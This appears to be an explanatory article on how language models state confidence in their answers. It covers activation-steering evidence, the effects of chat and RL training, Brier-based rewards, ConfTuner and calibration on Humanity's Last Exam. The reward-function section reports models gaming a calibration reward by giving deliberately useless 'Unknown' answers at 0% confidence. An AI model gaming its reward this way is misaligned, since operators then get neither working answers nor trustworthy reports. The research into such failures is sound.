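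Three-quarters of the options in this test were wrong and the models were far too confident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have lowered the ECE. The models were more confident in "their own" answers whether those were right or wrong, and the researchers didn't measure whether confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Reframing may therefore give the operator more realistic percentages without making mistakes easier to find.

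### Where the number comes from inside the model

A model that only imitated how people talk about certainty could also favour round numbers and defend its own answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether the stated figure has a source of its own. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, without written reasoning. In the prompt, the model's answer was followed by a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

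The model might wait until it reaches the colon to assess its answer, or it might assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result, and retrieve it later. An assessment stored at the line break after the answer can't be a response to the request for confidence, because the model hasn't seen that request yet.

To find out, the researchers altered the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. They found the direction in which activations differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then shifted the activations along that direction, one token position at a time. Shifting them at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Shifting them one token after the line break had no effect.

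The line break might simply hold a summary of the answer. The researchers tested this by moving its activations from one question to another. When they moved them from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer text stayed the same. Moving them between two questions with similar confidence didn't cause this drop.

They also blocked information from passing directly from particular earlier tokens to the colon. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed the rating in only about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test, while blocking the line break changed it in up to 21%. With a much longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the tokens in between.

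These tests are good evidence that the model stores an assessment before anyone asks for it. The results were broadly similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although in Magistral the information was spread over more of the text.

The stored assessment also contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Yet stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the answer's average log-probability did (0.75). Stated confidence is therefore more than imitation, but what it adds to the token probabilities may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

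Reasoning models also express confidence in their traces through words like "clearly" or "perhaps". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three estimates of the model's internal confidence with how decisive each step sounded. The match was imperfect, and training a model to reason didn't by itself improve it.

The internal estimates also disagreed. On very hard questions, QwQ-32B's average internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70, depending on the method, while its accuracy was 11%. One method divided a log-probability score by eight to fit it onto a scale from 0 to 1, so how closely the model's wording matches that estimate depends partly on the choice of divisor. An operator can't check the model's words against any of the three estimates as if it were the model's real confidence.

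### What chat training does to the number

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked base and chat versions of three models how confident they were in answers they had selected. Stated confidence rose with chat training in all nine combinations of model and question set. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | School science | Exam subjects | Common sense |
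|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, base | 82.2% | 64.1% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy, chat | 82.2% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| Stated confidence, base | 49.2% | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Stated confidence, chat | 90.4% | 91.8% | 91.1% |
| ECE of stated confidence, base | 0.330 | 0.166 | 0.240 |
| ECE of stated confidence, chat | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.159 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged about 48% and the chat model's about 91%, however hard the questions were. The chat model's ECE was low on school science because its accuracy there happened to be close to 91%, and higher on exam subjects because its accuracy was lower. Chat training therefore improved calibration on two of the question sets without making average confidence track difficulty any better.

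Training a model to reason can flatten the number further. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gains nothing from an accurate percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compared this with a reward that also depends on stated confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several texts, then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

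| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE matched its error rate on both familiar (37%) and unfamiliar (46%) questions, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100% would get exactly these scores. With the second reward, the stated percentages were informative, and accuracy was almost the same. On unfamiliar questions, though, the percentages were still too far from the actual frequency of correct answers for an operator to use them uncorrected.

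### Rewards for accurate percentages

The second reward is the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the model earns

$$y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the model states a confidence of $q = p$. This maximum rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and an accurate percentage.

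The first term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is either 0 or 1, so the model could get the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards on questions much like those above. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

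| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the best expected reward to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On such questions, a deliberately useless answer with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward than a real attempt, so accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. With rewards of this kind, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence.

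The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. A reward that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence is safe in theory, but it lowered accuracy on the easy problems in the second set from 53% to 33%. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore check its accuracy as well as its calibration.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. They let the model answer, check the answer, and then adjust only the probabilities of the confidence tokens. If the model can state the whole numbers from 0 to $N$, and gives the number $k$ a probability of $w_k$, the loss is

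$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{N} w_k\left(\frac{k}{N} - y\right)^2$$

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its stated confidence from those probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, stating $k$ has an expected error of $(k/N - p)^2$, plus the $p(1-p)$ that no model can remove. The loss is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the $k$ for which $k/N$ is closest to $p$. The training data needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, not a target confidence.

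Li and colleagues trained three chat models on one set of questions and tested them on that kind of question and four others. These are the ECEs of their stated confidence:

| Chat model | Trained questions, before | Trained questions, after | Average of all five sets, before | Average of all five sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |
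| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |

Qwen improved much less than the other two models, and its ECE on school maths didn't change. A proper scoring rule only determines which behaviour would be best, and training may not bring a model close to it. Still, the models had learned more than to write lower numbers. When asked to say "high", "medium" or "low" after training on percentages, they also ranked their answers better than models trained with two earlier methods.

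Finlay and colleagues apply the same principle by training the model to give one confidence figure before its reasoning and another after its answer. All these methods need access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model depends on its developer to apply them.

### Leading models on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many subjects, is one of the few tests that report stated confidence for leading models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* publishes a leaderboard with a calibration error for most of them. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The results below match a list of models from May 2026 in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the error of a model with the same accuracy that always states 100%:

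| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

Gemini, which topped the leaderboard in November 2026, stated percentages that were barely more realistic than a constant 100%. Its accuracy was 54.8% and its calibration error was 39, compared with 45 if it had always stated 100%. The second-placed model had an error of 20 at an accuracy of 46.5%, so its average stated confidence was at most about 67%. Large errors therefore aren't inevitable on questions this hard.

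When the test first appeared, models typically had errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%. Part of the improvement since then comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Some of the improvement predates the models in the table. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that those two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors.

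The test also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Its makers accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it, which selects for questions where a plausible answer is wrong. On the more ordinary questions that Dai and Wang used, the ECE was 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. An operator who finds a model's percentages accurate on typical posts should therefore check them separately on posts that moderators find hard.
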